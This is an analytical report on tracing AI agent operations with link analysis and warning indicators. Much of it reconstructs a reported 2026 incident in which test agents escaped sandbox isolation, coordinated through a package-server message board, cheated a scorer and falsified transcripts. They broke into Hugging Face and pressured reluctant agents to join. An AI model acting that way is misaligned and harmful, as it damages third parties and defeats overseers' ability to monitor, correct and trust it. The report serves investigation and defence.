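The operation seems the best unit for warning of further attacks, because it can continue after every run and account has been replaced. It is also the unit that depends most on the analyst's judgement. Two strangers who give the same model similar goals may well end up with similar methods and targets, and an analyst could easily mistake their work for one campaign. It is therefore best to score "same operation" and "same principal" as separate claims. A court or a provider will usually need evidence about a principal or an account, so investigators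 have to keep those records even if they organise their work around operations.

### Identifiers for agents

The alternative is to give each agent a unique identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it for users). Later that year, Chan and colleagues developed the idea by analogy with an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. An agent's ID would contain a unique string for the instance, with links to documentation of the system, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created it or it created.

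In one of their scenarios, a user's agent creates sub-agents, perhaps with several deployers, to make scam phone calls. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. The links can also break, for example if a user copies text by hand from one session into another.

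An ID is only useful as evidence if it is hard to forge. A digital signature can show who issued the ID, but something must also tie the ID to the agent's actual output, or an attacker could attach someone else's ID to their own agent. Chan and colleagues warn that trusting IDs too much could lead to false accusations, and advise against using them as the only evidence. Xu and Li point out that even a sound signature confirms only the identity an agent's operator claims, and that a simple script can use that identity without any model involved.

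An ID also has to be usable outside the system that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Local identifiers would let a provider connect runs on its own service, but an investigator comparing two providers would need global identifiers or a way to match one provider's local identifiers to the other's.

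### Where standards and adoption stand

In 2026 the standards for identifying AI agents were still unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked whether an agent's identifying data should be fixed or last only for a task. The answer affects what investigators can count as one suspect. Short-lived credentials are safer against theft, but they make it harder to connect one day's activity with the next unless someone records who received them.

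*AI Identity* (2026) finds that standards bodies mostly treat agents as workloads (running programs) rather than users. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, would give each agent a verifiable identity document, but the draft is an individual submission, not an agreed standard. Under Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents, an agent publishes a card describing itself, but signing the card is optional.

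NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, October 2026) sets out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

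Governments have similar gaps. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August 2026 that there was no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). His office planned to begin pilots that autumn. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that in November a World Bank specialist, Marie Eichholtzer, rated existing public infrastructure as strong at authenticating a person who approves an agent's action, but only partial at establishing whom the agent acts for.

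Adoption was low among commercial products too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AI. Six looked to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that a website could verify where they came from.

### If hostile operators don't register

One objection is that hostile operators won't register their agents. The usual reply is that unregistered activity then becomes a reason to investigate, much as a missing number plate gives the police a reason to stop a car.

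How much a missing signature tells an analyst depends on how many lawful agents sign their requests. If lawful traffic came equally from the 30 products in the index, and hostile agents never signed, a missing signature would have a likelihood ratio of 30/29, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. If 99% of lawful agents signed, the ratio would be 100, and prior odds of 1 to 10,000 that an agent was hostile would become 1 to 100. That would justify a closer look or a limit on what the agent can do, but not an accusation.

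Hostile operators might also steal or borrow IDs. If half of them did, the ratio for a missing ID would drop to 50, and a valid ID would only halve the odds that an agent was hostile. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents. Fewer lawful agents would then lack IDs, but attackers could also use the service unless it checked who was applying.

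A person at a browser has no agent ID either, so a missing ID is most informative on channels reserved for agents. Elsewhere, a service must first work out whether the visitor is an agent. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, and would focus any ID requirement on consequential actions such as large payments and contacting people. Services could limit how often unidentified agents make requests without shutting them out.

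Identifiers may be most useful when an agent causes harm that nobody ordered, since no one has planned to conceal it. In another of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a malfunctioning agent disrupts several online services. Each service reports the same ID, so the deployer can find the agent and shut it down. This works as long as the agent keeps using its own credentials. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access, and its later actions would appear under someone else's name.

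## Do copies of a model need the ties that link analysis looks for?

Link analysis works because human accomplices have to deal with each other. They exchange calls and money, and many have known each other for years. Researchers have studied how much contact terrorist cells and smuggling rings need, how well they can hide it, and what happens when police remove a central member. Copies of one model may need much less contact than human accomplices do.

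### Ties in human conspiracies

Sparrow (1991), in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence*, warned that police never see the whole of a criminal network. The gaps aren't random, because investigators look hardest where they already suspect something. The network's boundaries are also fuzzy, because important criminals often deal with several groups and an analyst has no obvious place to stop adding people. Ties strengthen and weaken from month to month, but a chart shows them as fixed.

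These problems affect any attempt to find the central people in a network. A node's degree is the number of nodes it is directly tied to. Its betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. Suppose a smuggling ring has one organiser and 11 couriers who deal only with him. His degree is 11 and each courier's is 1. The couriers form 55 pairs, and the only path between any two of them runs through the organiser, so his betweenness is 55 and theirs is zero. If police arrest him, the couriers lose their only connection with each other, and the ring may collapse.

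Sparrow considered betweenness a better guide to a network's weak points than degree, which partly measures whom the police have watched most. He added that the best target is also hard to replace. Arresting an organiser does little damage if someone else already has the same contacts.

Krebs (2002), in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, used newspaper reports and other public documents to map the ties among the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001. He first linked men who had lived or studied together. Only 27 of the 171 possible pairs had such a tie, and the shortest path between two hijackers averaged 4.75 steps, which is very long for such a small group. Adding six temporary ties from meetings, including one in Las Vegas, cut the average to 2.79. The group seems to have kept its members apart for safety, then accepted the risk of a few meetings to get the work done.

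Krebs also mapped a wider network of 37 people, which included accomplices who never boarded the planes. Mohamed Atta, whom investigators regarded as the ringleader, had the highest degree, but another hijacker, Nawaf Alhazmi, had slightly higher betweenness. Krebs cautioned that a single newly discovered tie could change the rankings.

Krebs mapped the network after the attack, starting from 19 names that investigators had just made public. The hijackers' old ties were mostly dormant while they were in the United States, so their phone records there might have shown little of the network. Krebs thought it was much harder to map a network in time to prevent a crime than to help prosecute one. *Social Network Analysis and Law Enforcement* describes research in the field as largely retrospective too, often by years. The path lengths are good evidence of how the hijackers organised themselves,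 but they don't show that analysts could have found them before the attack.

Other groups face the same choice as the hijackers. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) describes it for drug traffickers. Coordinating and sharing information makes a group efficient but exposes it. Dividing the group into compartments protects it but makes it less flexible and harder to expand.

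*The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (2009) treats this as an optimisation problem. If every member runs the same risk of exposure, the best balance is either a star, like the organiser and his couriers, or a complete graph, in which everyone is tied to everyone else. For 12 people, a star needs 11 ties and a complete graph 66. The star suits a group whose messages outsiders are likely to detect, because it gives them the least to detect. If detection is unlikely, the extra ties of a complete graph add little risk and let information travel faster. When the risk depends on a member's position, the best structure may instead be a wheel (a ring with a hub) or a ring with extra ties.

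Two drug investigations gave police a rare chance to watch how a group responds to pressure. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, studied a Montreal group from which police seized 11 shipments over two years, making no arrests until the end. They found that the network became less centralised and that the critical people changed. *Come at the king, you best not miss* describes a case in which police arrested a key player and monitored the others for another year. The others became more careful and less efficient, but they kept working together. Arresting a central person may therefore slow a group without ending it. Husslage, Lindelauf and Hamers (2012), in *Leaderless Covert Networks*, note that a group without clear leaders is even better able to withstand the loss of its most important members.

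### What copies can do without

Analysts who expand a graph from a known suspect rely heavily on the suspect's past contacts. *The Use of Structures in Communication Networks to Track Membership* describes how they combine these with present contacts to form a "trust network".

A copy of a model has no former contacts. The hijackers had school, family and training camps in common, which gave them reasons to trust each other. Whoever launches 12 copies can give them all the same instructions, without approaching a stranger who might go to the police, and no copy has to earn the others' trust. The copies' closest equivalent to a shared past is their training, which every lawful user's copy also has, so it can't narrow the search.

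Losing a member also matters less, because the copies are, in Sparrow's terms, substitutes for each other from the start. If the organiser of the smuggling ring were an agent, stopping it would cut off the other 11 only until a person or an automatic program started a new run from the same weights. The new run would lack only what the old one hadn't saved elsewhere.

Copies may also mislead analysts who use a test that Sparrow suggested for finding aliases. If two names in a database have no direct tie but share many contacts, they may belong to one person, since two people with so many shared contacts would normally have met. Agents that use the same servers and accounts but never contact each other would fit this pattern. An analyst would merge them into one suspect, which would be wrong if the aim were to count runs but probably right if it were to find the account or principal behind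 them.

The association assumption is largely wrong about earlier ties between copies, but copies will find it harder to avoid communicating. Training gives them the same knowledge and habits, but they don't share what each one learns afterwards. If one copy finds a password, the other 11 won't have it until the first sends it to them or leaves it somewhere they can read it. An operation whose members depend on each other's discoveries therefore still needs a channel, although a single shared file might be enough. If they only need to make the same choices, they might manage without a channel.

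### Choosing alike without a message

People can sometimes coordinate without talking. Two strangers who win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100 often say 1, 50 or 100, because these numbers stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models have focal points too. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, participants simply picked an option. In another, they tried to make the same choice as an unseen partner. The measure was the coordination index:

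**CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))**

Here n is the number of answers, and mⱼ is the number for option j. The index is the chance that two answers taken at random will match. If six of ten answers were for one option and four were for another, the index would be (30 + 12)/90, or 47%. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised score, which is roughly 1 if the choices are random.

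| Normalised score | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, simply pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, try to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, simply pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, try to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

On a question with five options, a score of 2.02 means two answers match 40% of the time, and a score of 1.12 means 22%. The models' lead over people was largest when they had no reason to match. When people tried to match, they nearly caught up with the Llama models and slightly beat the Qwen models in Nottingham. The models seem to have matched mainly because they were alike, and less because they were good at anticipating a partner.

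More reasoning didn't help either. Aharon and colleagues found that one model, GPT-oss-120B, often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list, which works only if its partner sees the same order. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families. The Llama and Qwen scores each combine several related models, so exact copies might match even more often. Most of these models were old by late 2026, so the scores may not hold for newer ones.

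In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of one Qwen model ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, without exchanging messages. The copies' prompts differed only in a label, for example Leader or Follower. The pair completed 96.7% of 150 episodes when both had to choose the same target at the same moment, but only 40.7% when they had to choose different targets.

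A short calculation shows why copies are bad at splitting up. If two copies choose independently and have the same probability pₖ of choosing each target k, they collide with probability Σ pₖ², which is at least 1/K for K targets. With eight targets, they therefore have at most a 7/8 chance of choosing different ones. Each success removes two targets, so the chance of four successes in a row is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. The agents had ten steps rather than four, which gave them some room to recover from collisions.

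Removing the randomness makes this worse. *LoopBench* (2025) arranged models in a ring and asked each one to choose a different colour from its neighbours. It did not use simple fixed rules as a baseline because they provably fail in such a ring. If every agent starts with the same colour and follows the same rule, they all detect the clash and switch to the same new colour, over and over.

How much copies need to coordinate depends heavily on the number of targets. If 12 copies each had to choose a different one of 12 jobs in a single step, their best chance of success would be 12!/12¹², or about 1 in 18,600. With 1,000 jobs, it would be about 94% if they chose evenly at random. Copies that search the internet for any weak server may therefore hardly need to coordinate, while copies dividing up one company's network without coordination would repeatedly interfere with each other.

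Yuan and colleagues overcame this with a prompt that had each agent work out from the scene how to divide the work, then take the share that matched its label. Success rose to 99.3% when the agents had to split up and 100% when they had to match. The agents still sent no messages, but someone had to give them different labels, and both had to be able to see which targets remained. An investigator might find the labels in the instructions that launched the agents, and the record of remaining targets in whatever system they were all watching.

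Different models also often give the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models, but it compared them on only 46 questions, and not every result was statistically significant.

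These experiments make it likely that copies can often make matching choices without exchanging messages if they see the same thing and have few options. They are much weaker evidence that copies could run a long intrusion this way. The multiple-choice questions had only a few possible answers, and the agents taking targets had the same view of the scene throughout. In a real network, copies would soon be reading different files and error messages, and their choices would probably diverge.

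The similarity is a problem for analysts even if it never helps an attacker. Suppose two intruders each choose one of eight companies, and both choose the same one. If accomplices always agree on a target and unconnected people choose at random, the match has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of their working together. If unconnected copies of one model would choose alike 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. An analyst who treated the copies like people would greatly overestimate the evidence of coordination.

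### Twelve agents and one page

When agents do use a channel, the usual kind of chart can hide how they used it. Suppose investigators recover the log of a web page where 12 agents left messages for each other, much as the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face used a message board. A common way to chart shared membership is to join everyone who belongs to the same group, which would link all 12 agents to each other regardless of who answered whom. *One-mode projection analysis and design of covert affiliation networks*, by Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, uses this method for covert cells, turning lists of who belongs to which cell into a graph of ties between people.

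If analysts link every pair of the 12 agents that used the page, they get 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 ties, and every agent has a degree of 11. Since every pair has a direct tie, no shortest path passes through a third agent, and every agent's betweenness is zero. The graph gives the analysts no reason to look at one agent before another. It would be the same whether the group had no leader and everyone dealt with everyone, or one agent posted orders and the other 11 only reported back.

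A simple improvement is to keep the page as a node in the graph and tie each agent to it instead of to the other agents. The page then has a degree of 12 and a betweenness of 66, so it is the obvious thing to watch or shut down, but the agents are still indistinguishable from one another.

To tell them apart, analysts need to use what the log contains. Suppose it shows this sequence:

- At 10:00, agent 1 posts six jobs, and agents 2 to 7 each reply to claim one.
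- At 10:40, agent 4 posts a password it has found, and agents 8 to 11 then use it.
- Agent 12 posts progress notes that nobody answers.

The analysts can now draw an arrow from each agent that supplied something to each agent that used it, which replaces the 66 ties with ten arrows.

| Agent | Agents it supplied | Shortest paths through it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

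Agent 1 looks like the organiser. Agent 4 is its only link to the four agents that used the password. Agent 12, which had as many ties as any other agent in the first graph, has no arrows. It may still have read everything on the page, so the analysts should also check the web server's record of who opened which message.

Analysts have long used direction this way with human networks. Sparrow describes telephone analysis in which arrows show who called whom, and the pattern can give crude clues to a group's command structure. He also recommended treating the drugs and the money in a supply network as separate flows, since stopping either one is enough to shut the group down. Here, the analysts could draw one graph for the jobs and another for the password.

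Timing helps check the arrows. If agent 9 had used the password at 10:15, it couldn't have learned it from a message posted at 10:40. But two messages close together in time are weak evidence of a connection, because agents launched together may reach the same stage of their work at the same time. A direct reply or a quotation from an earlier message is much stronger evidence.

Reused material is the hardest to judge because copies are similar. Two agents might independently produce the same 20 lines of code, the same obvious file name, or even the same unusual mistake if the model tends to make it. But a model is very unlikely to produce a long random password by chance, so if the same one turns up in a second agent's work, either it passed between them or both agents found it in the same place. The server's records may show which happened, if agent 8 opened agent 4's message just before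 logging in.

Even with the better graph, stopping agents 1 and 4 might achieve little, because their messages would still be on the page, where new copies could read them and carry on. Changing the password would stop all four agents that relied on it and any copies that replaced them. Closing the page would leave the whole group without its job list until the agents found another channel. In a group of copies, the centrality of a message, password or page may therefore matter more than that of any agent.

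## What network did the agents form in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face gives link analysts an unusual chance to test their methods on AI agents, because OpenAI, which ran the agents, kept their messages and much of their reasoning. The agents were taking a hacking test, and about 700 of them, without being told to attack anyone, broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for ways to cheat.

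Three organisations have published accounts of the attack. Hugging Face published a technical timeline in July 2026, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day as OpenAI's report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. They did the work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

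### How the attack unfolded

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. But the agents all fetched software packages from the same internal server, which ran a program called Artifactory. An agent could leave a message there by creating a folder with the message as its name.

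OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, posted a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted messages. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts (the records of each run) and reject answers obtained this way, so they spent much of their later work trying to fool it.

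Some agents looked to Hugging Face for information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them posted Hugging Face login credentials it had found exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's machines. Within 13 hours of that step, agents had administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company locked them out on 13 July.

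### Who dealt with whom

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

The agents addressed each other by name, so an analyst can map who replied to whom. This is more useful than linking every pair of agents that used the board, which would produce about 719,000 ties and reveal almost nothing. Of about 63,000 messages that were not files, Wijk and colleagues identified nearly 25,000 as replies that named a sender or recipient. Analysts could therefore draw at least 39% of these messages as arrows between agents, and probably many more, because the rule for identifying replies was strict.

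On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, so it could run longer. The successor, whose full name OpenAI redacted, became the most prominent coordinator of the group's early work. It sent about 20% of all assignments on the board that day, but its share fell to about 5% by 11 July. Over the periods when it was active, it sent roughly 10%.

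The successor's influence was wider than its share of assignments suggests, because the agents it gave tasks to often split them up and passed parts on. Of 30 runs that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received a task that originated with the successor. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. A count of direct ties would miss most of this influence, so analysts need to follow assignments through several steps.

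Even then, the most influential agent on the board did not lead the attack. The successor sent some assignments for it but was mostly busy with other work. PHASEONE10841 seems to have come up with the idea of looking for Hugging Face credentials. A second agent found them and later got the server to disclose data. A third reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in. JAN183411, the first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's machines, then became one of the attack's main coordinators.

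Analysts who graphed all the assignments would therefore have focused on the wrong agent, whereas graphing only the messages about Hugging Face would have led them to JAN183411 and a few others. This supports Sparrow's advice to chart each flow in a network separately. But analysts could follow that advice only if they could read the messages, because they couldn't tell from metadata alone which assignments concerned Hugging Face.

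### What was human about the group

Much of the agents' organisation resembled that of criminal groups. Agents specialised in different parts of the attack, and coordinators told others which part to take. Agents also declared who owned a shared file, asked others to hold off changing it, and vetoed risky plans. The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

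The successor also told some long-running agents to recruit others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' chances of passing the test. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose, whereas a human recruiter would usually look for people he could trust. They sometimes applied pressure. When one agent was reluctant to take part, another told it that its chances were already spoiled and that its sacrifice would help hundreds.

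The agents did not need to build trust slowly, as human conspirators usually do. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model recorded interest in the scorer for 97 and a direct assignment or division of labour for only 25. These labels overlap and the researchers did not check them closely, but they suggest that most agents joined because they shared a goal, and that orders mattered less.

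The agents were in similar situations beforehand. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. An analyst could have predicted which agents would join more accurately from a list of tasks and reasoning budgets than from a list of earlier contacts.

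OpenAI thinks the agents' training also made the message board more likely. The company had trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool, and its investigators later found that some agents had learned in training to improvise communication channels when they didn't have it. Shared training could help explain why so many copies knew what to do once they met, though it did not show which copies would meet.

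Copies also came up with the same ideas independently. PHASEONE10841 started a message board without knowing that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent seems to have come up with the same idea without having seen the first mailbox, and other agents then copied the second version. An analyst who reasonably assumed that one agent had copied another's mailbox would have been wrong about the first two mailboxes but right about the later ones.

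The agents themselves had trouble confirming who had written a message. Each name on the board usually belonged to one agent, but anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages, and they signed 429 messages that day. The signatures showed only that the same key holder had written several messages, because nothing tied a key to a particular run.

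### When the coordinators disappeared

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators' AI model had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. The runs that stopped came from two batches with different start times. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect an outside process ended them.

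The attack slowed but did not stop after the group lost all its coordinators at once, a situation police rarely get to observe. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of the attackers' actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July. OpenAI lists several important steps after the coordinators had gone, including the theft of source code almost a day later, in the first hour of 13 July.

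The remaining agents were probably able to continue because they still had the stolen credentials and the tools that others had posted. The reason they slowed down is less clear. Losing the coordinators may have mattered less than the drop in activity suggests, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time and the agents had found little on Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

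Files kept the operation's results available for even longer. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a stored signing key and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access to it. An analyst who looked only for messages between agents might have found no link between the two groups, even though the second relied on the first group's work.

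### The signs beforehand

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. The table lists the main ones, together with Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI's staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other notes on the package server, and some reached the internet without permission | A team noticed both around 26 May, but OpenAI's report mentions no action that followed |
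| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw the message board, but on-call staff decided that the run could continue |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents made the package server unavailable | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
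| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests linked to the package server | Responders traced them to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs within six hours |

The scanning in June was weak evidence of an attack on outsiders, because some agents in a test of hacking skills will scan networks even if they never intend to leave the test. The likelihood ratio may have been close to 1. The notes were more informative, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so they had no legitimate reason to write to each other. But the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents didn't realise in early July that the board existed or that it mattered, even though responders had seen it a week earlier.

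OpenAI responded to the outage as though the group were a software fault. Staff rebuilt the server, which closed the hole the agents had used and erased their messages. This did not prevent a new group from forming, because the agents launched afterwards had the same impossible tasks and the same tendency to seek out other agents. They had a new message board within two days.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both judgements depend on knowing what came next. To judge how good a warning the notes were, an analyst would also need to know how often agents had left notes and no attack followed, which OpenAI doesn't report.

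### How the two investigations became one

By 19 July, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an unknown attacker and OpenAI was investigating trouble on its own package server, but neither company had connected the two cases. No person had planned the attack, so no witness or informant could have told them about the connection.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through objects such as credentials and a storage account. OpenAI's responders had found that the agents kept stolen data and tools in an account at a file-storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files there and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. It added that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name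 of OpenAI's package server.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, presents the cancelled credentials as what made OpenAI realise that the two cases were one. OpenAI's own report says only that the credentials raised this possibility. That caution seems right, because an unrelated intruder could also have found the two credentials if they were among those that users had left exposed online.

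Some invented numbers illustrate how much the other objects added. Suppose that before the conversation the odds were 1 to 100 that OpenAI's agents had carried out the break-in. If one in 20 unrelated intruders would have used the same credentials, that match has a likelihood ratio of about 20 and raises the odds to 1 to 5. If only one in 1,000 would have left the name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's records, that match then raises the odds to 200 to 1. The storage account is partly the same evidence as the credentials, because the responders had found the credentials in it. The account's login had also leaked online, so another intruder could have used it.

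This was ordinary link analysis, except that the nodes were a credential, a server name and an account instead of people. It worked without anyone knowing how many agents there were or which was in charge. But each company held only part of the graph. Hugging Face had the server's name in its records, though the name may not have meant much until OpenAI recognised it. OpenAI could not tell that the credentials mattered before hearing from Hugging Face.

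### How reliable the records are

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but the agents in those transcripts had written only about a quarter of the messages about the attack. Sparrow described the same problem in police files, which have gaps wherever investigators haven't looked. With the larger set, the researchers could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent or its script.

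Because some transcripts were missing, they at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned from the fuller set that it was an agent's name. PHASEONE was the best-connected agent in the network, and a chart drawn after their first visit could have left it out.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent altered the record of what a command did. In some cases the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the alterations the researchers found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the scorer and gave little thought to human investigators. The researchers could have missed subtler changes. They saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board, but agents had regained administrator access to the server before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

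There was too much material for people to read in the time available, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a while. It once described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that the model had misled them deliberately, but they couldn't rule it out. The figure of 700 attackers and most of the statements about the agents' motives come from the model's classifications. The count of messages is more reliable because it comes mainly from simple pattern-matching on the board.

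The order of events is also uncertain in places. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the researchers estimated the times from occasions when an agent checked a clock. The typical error was about 12 seconds where these checks were frequent, but some estimates may be hours off. These errors have little effect on the outline of the attack, but they could make it hard to tell which of two agents had an idea first.

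OpenAI could also redact the researchers' report and set the dates it covered. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They add that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and this affected some drafting choices.

An outside analyst would have much less to work with. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the victim's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered and sorted into about 6,280 clusters. Most of this evidence came from logs on a rented sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base, and Hugging Face compared those logs with its own records. The company could reconstruct the attacker's actions in great detail. Its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correctly attributed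 the break-in to "an autonomous AI agent system". But the passage Schneier quotes refers to the attacker as "the agent", while OpenAI's records showed about 700 agents, some of which coordinated the others.

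## Which warning signs disappear when an AI plans internally?

Weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving each other notes and scanning the internal network, but did not recognise this as a sign of a coming attack. Intelligence services try to avoid this mistake by deciding in advance which signs matter, a method called indications-and-warning analysis. An analyst lists the steps an adversary would have to take before an attack, works out what an observer could see at each step, and watches for those signs, or indicators. For instance, an army preparing to invade has to move fuel and ammunition forward, so analysts watch its depots and railway yards.

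Kritz (2024) credits much of the idea of indicators to Cynthia Grabo of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who wrote *Anticipating Surprise*, a book on strategic warning. Indicators can be objects, such as photographs or computer files, or behaviour, such as a group buying bomb-making materials.

The method rests on the preparation assumption. *Pre-Incident Indicators*, a US defence course text, states it most strongly, claiming that "Pre-incident indicators will exist in every terrorist incident." But it is harder to agree on what the indicators are. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting at which military planners argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as an unmistakable sign of war, without getting closer to agreement. The indicators may also not appear in a fixed order. Schuurman (2015) examined seven cases of home-grown jihadists and divided the run-up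 to an attack into seven phases, but found the real process chaotic. An analyst who expects the phases in order may therefore wait for a sign of one that the plotters have already skipped.

### What human attackers leave behind

Smith, Damphousse and Roberts (2006), in *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents*, studied selected terrorist groups and incidents in the United States from 1980 to 2002. They found that planning for a specific attack began two to three months beforehand on average, with about two and a half known preparatory acts per incident. About half of the terrorists lived and prepared fairly close to the target, and a quarter several hundred miles away. *Terrorism Databases for Analysis* puts the start of preparations at three to four months before the attack and lists meetings, phone calls, purchases and banking as the most common acts.

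Terrorist groups differ widely in how soon before an attack they prepare. In the 60 US cases covered by Smith's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior*, 48% of the known preparatory acts took place in the last week before the attack, but the share was 80% for environmental groups and 21% for international groups. The same purchase could therefore mean that an attack was days or months away, depending on which group made the purchase.

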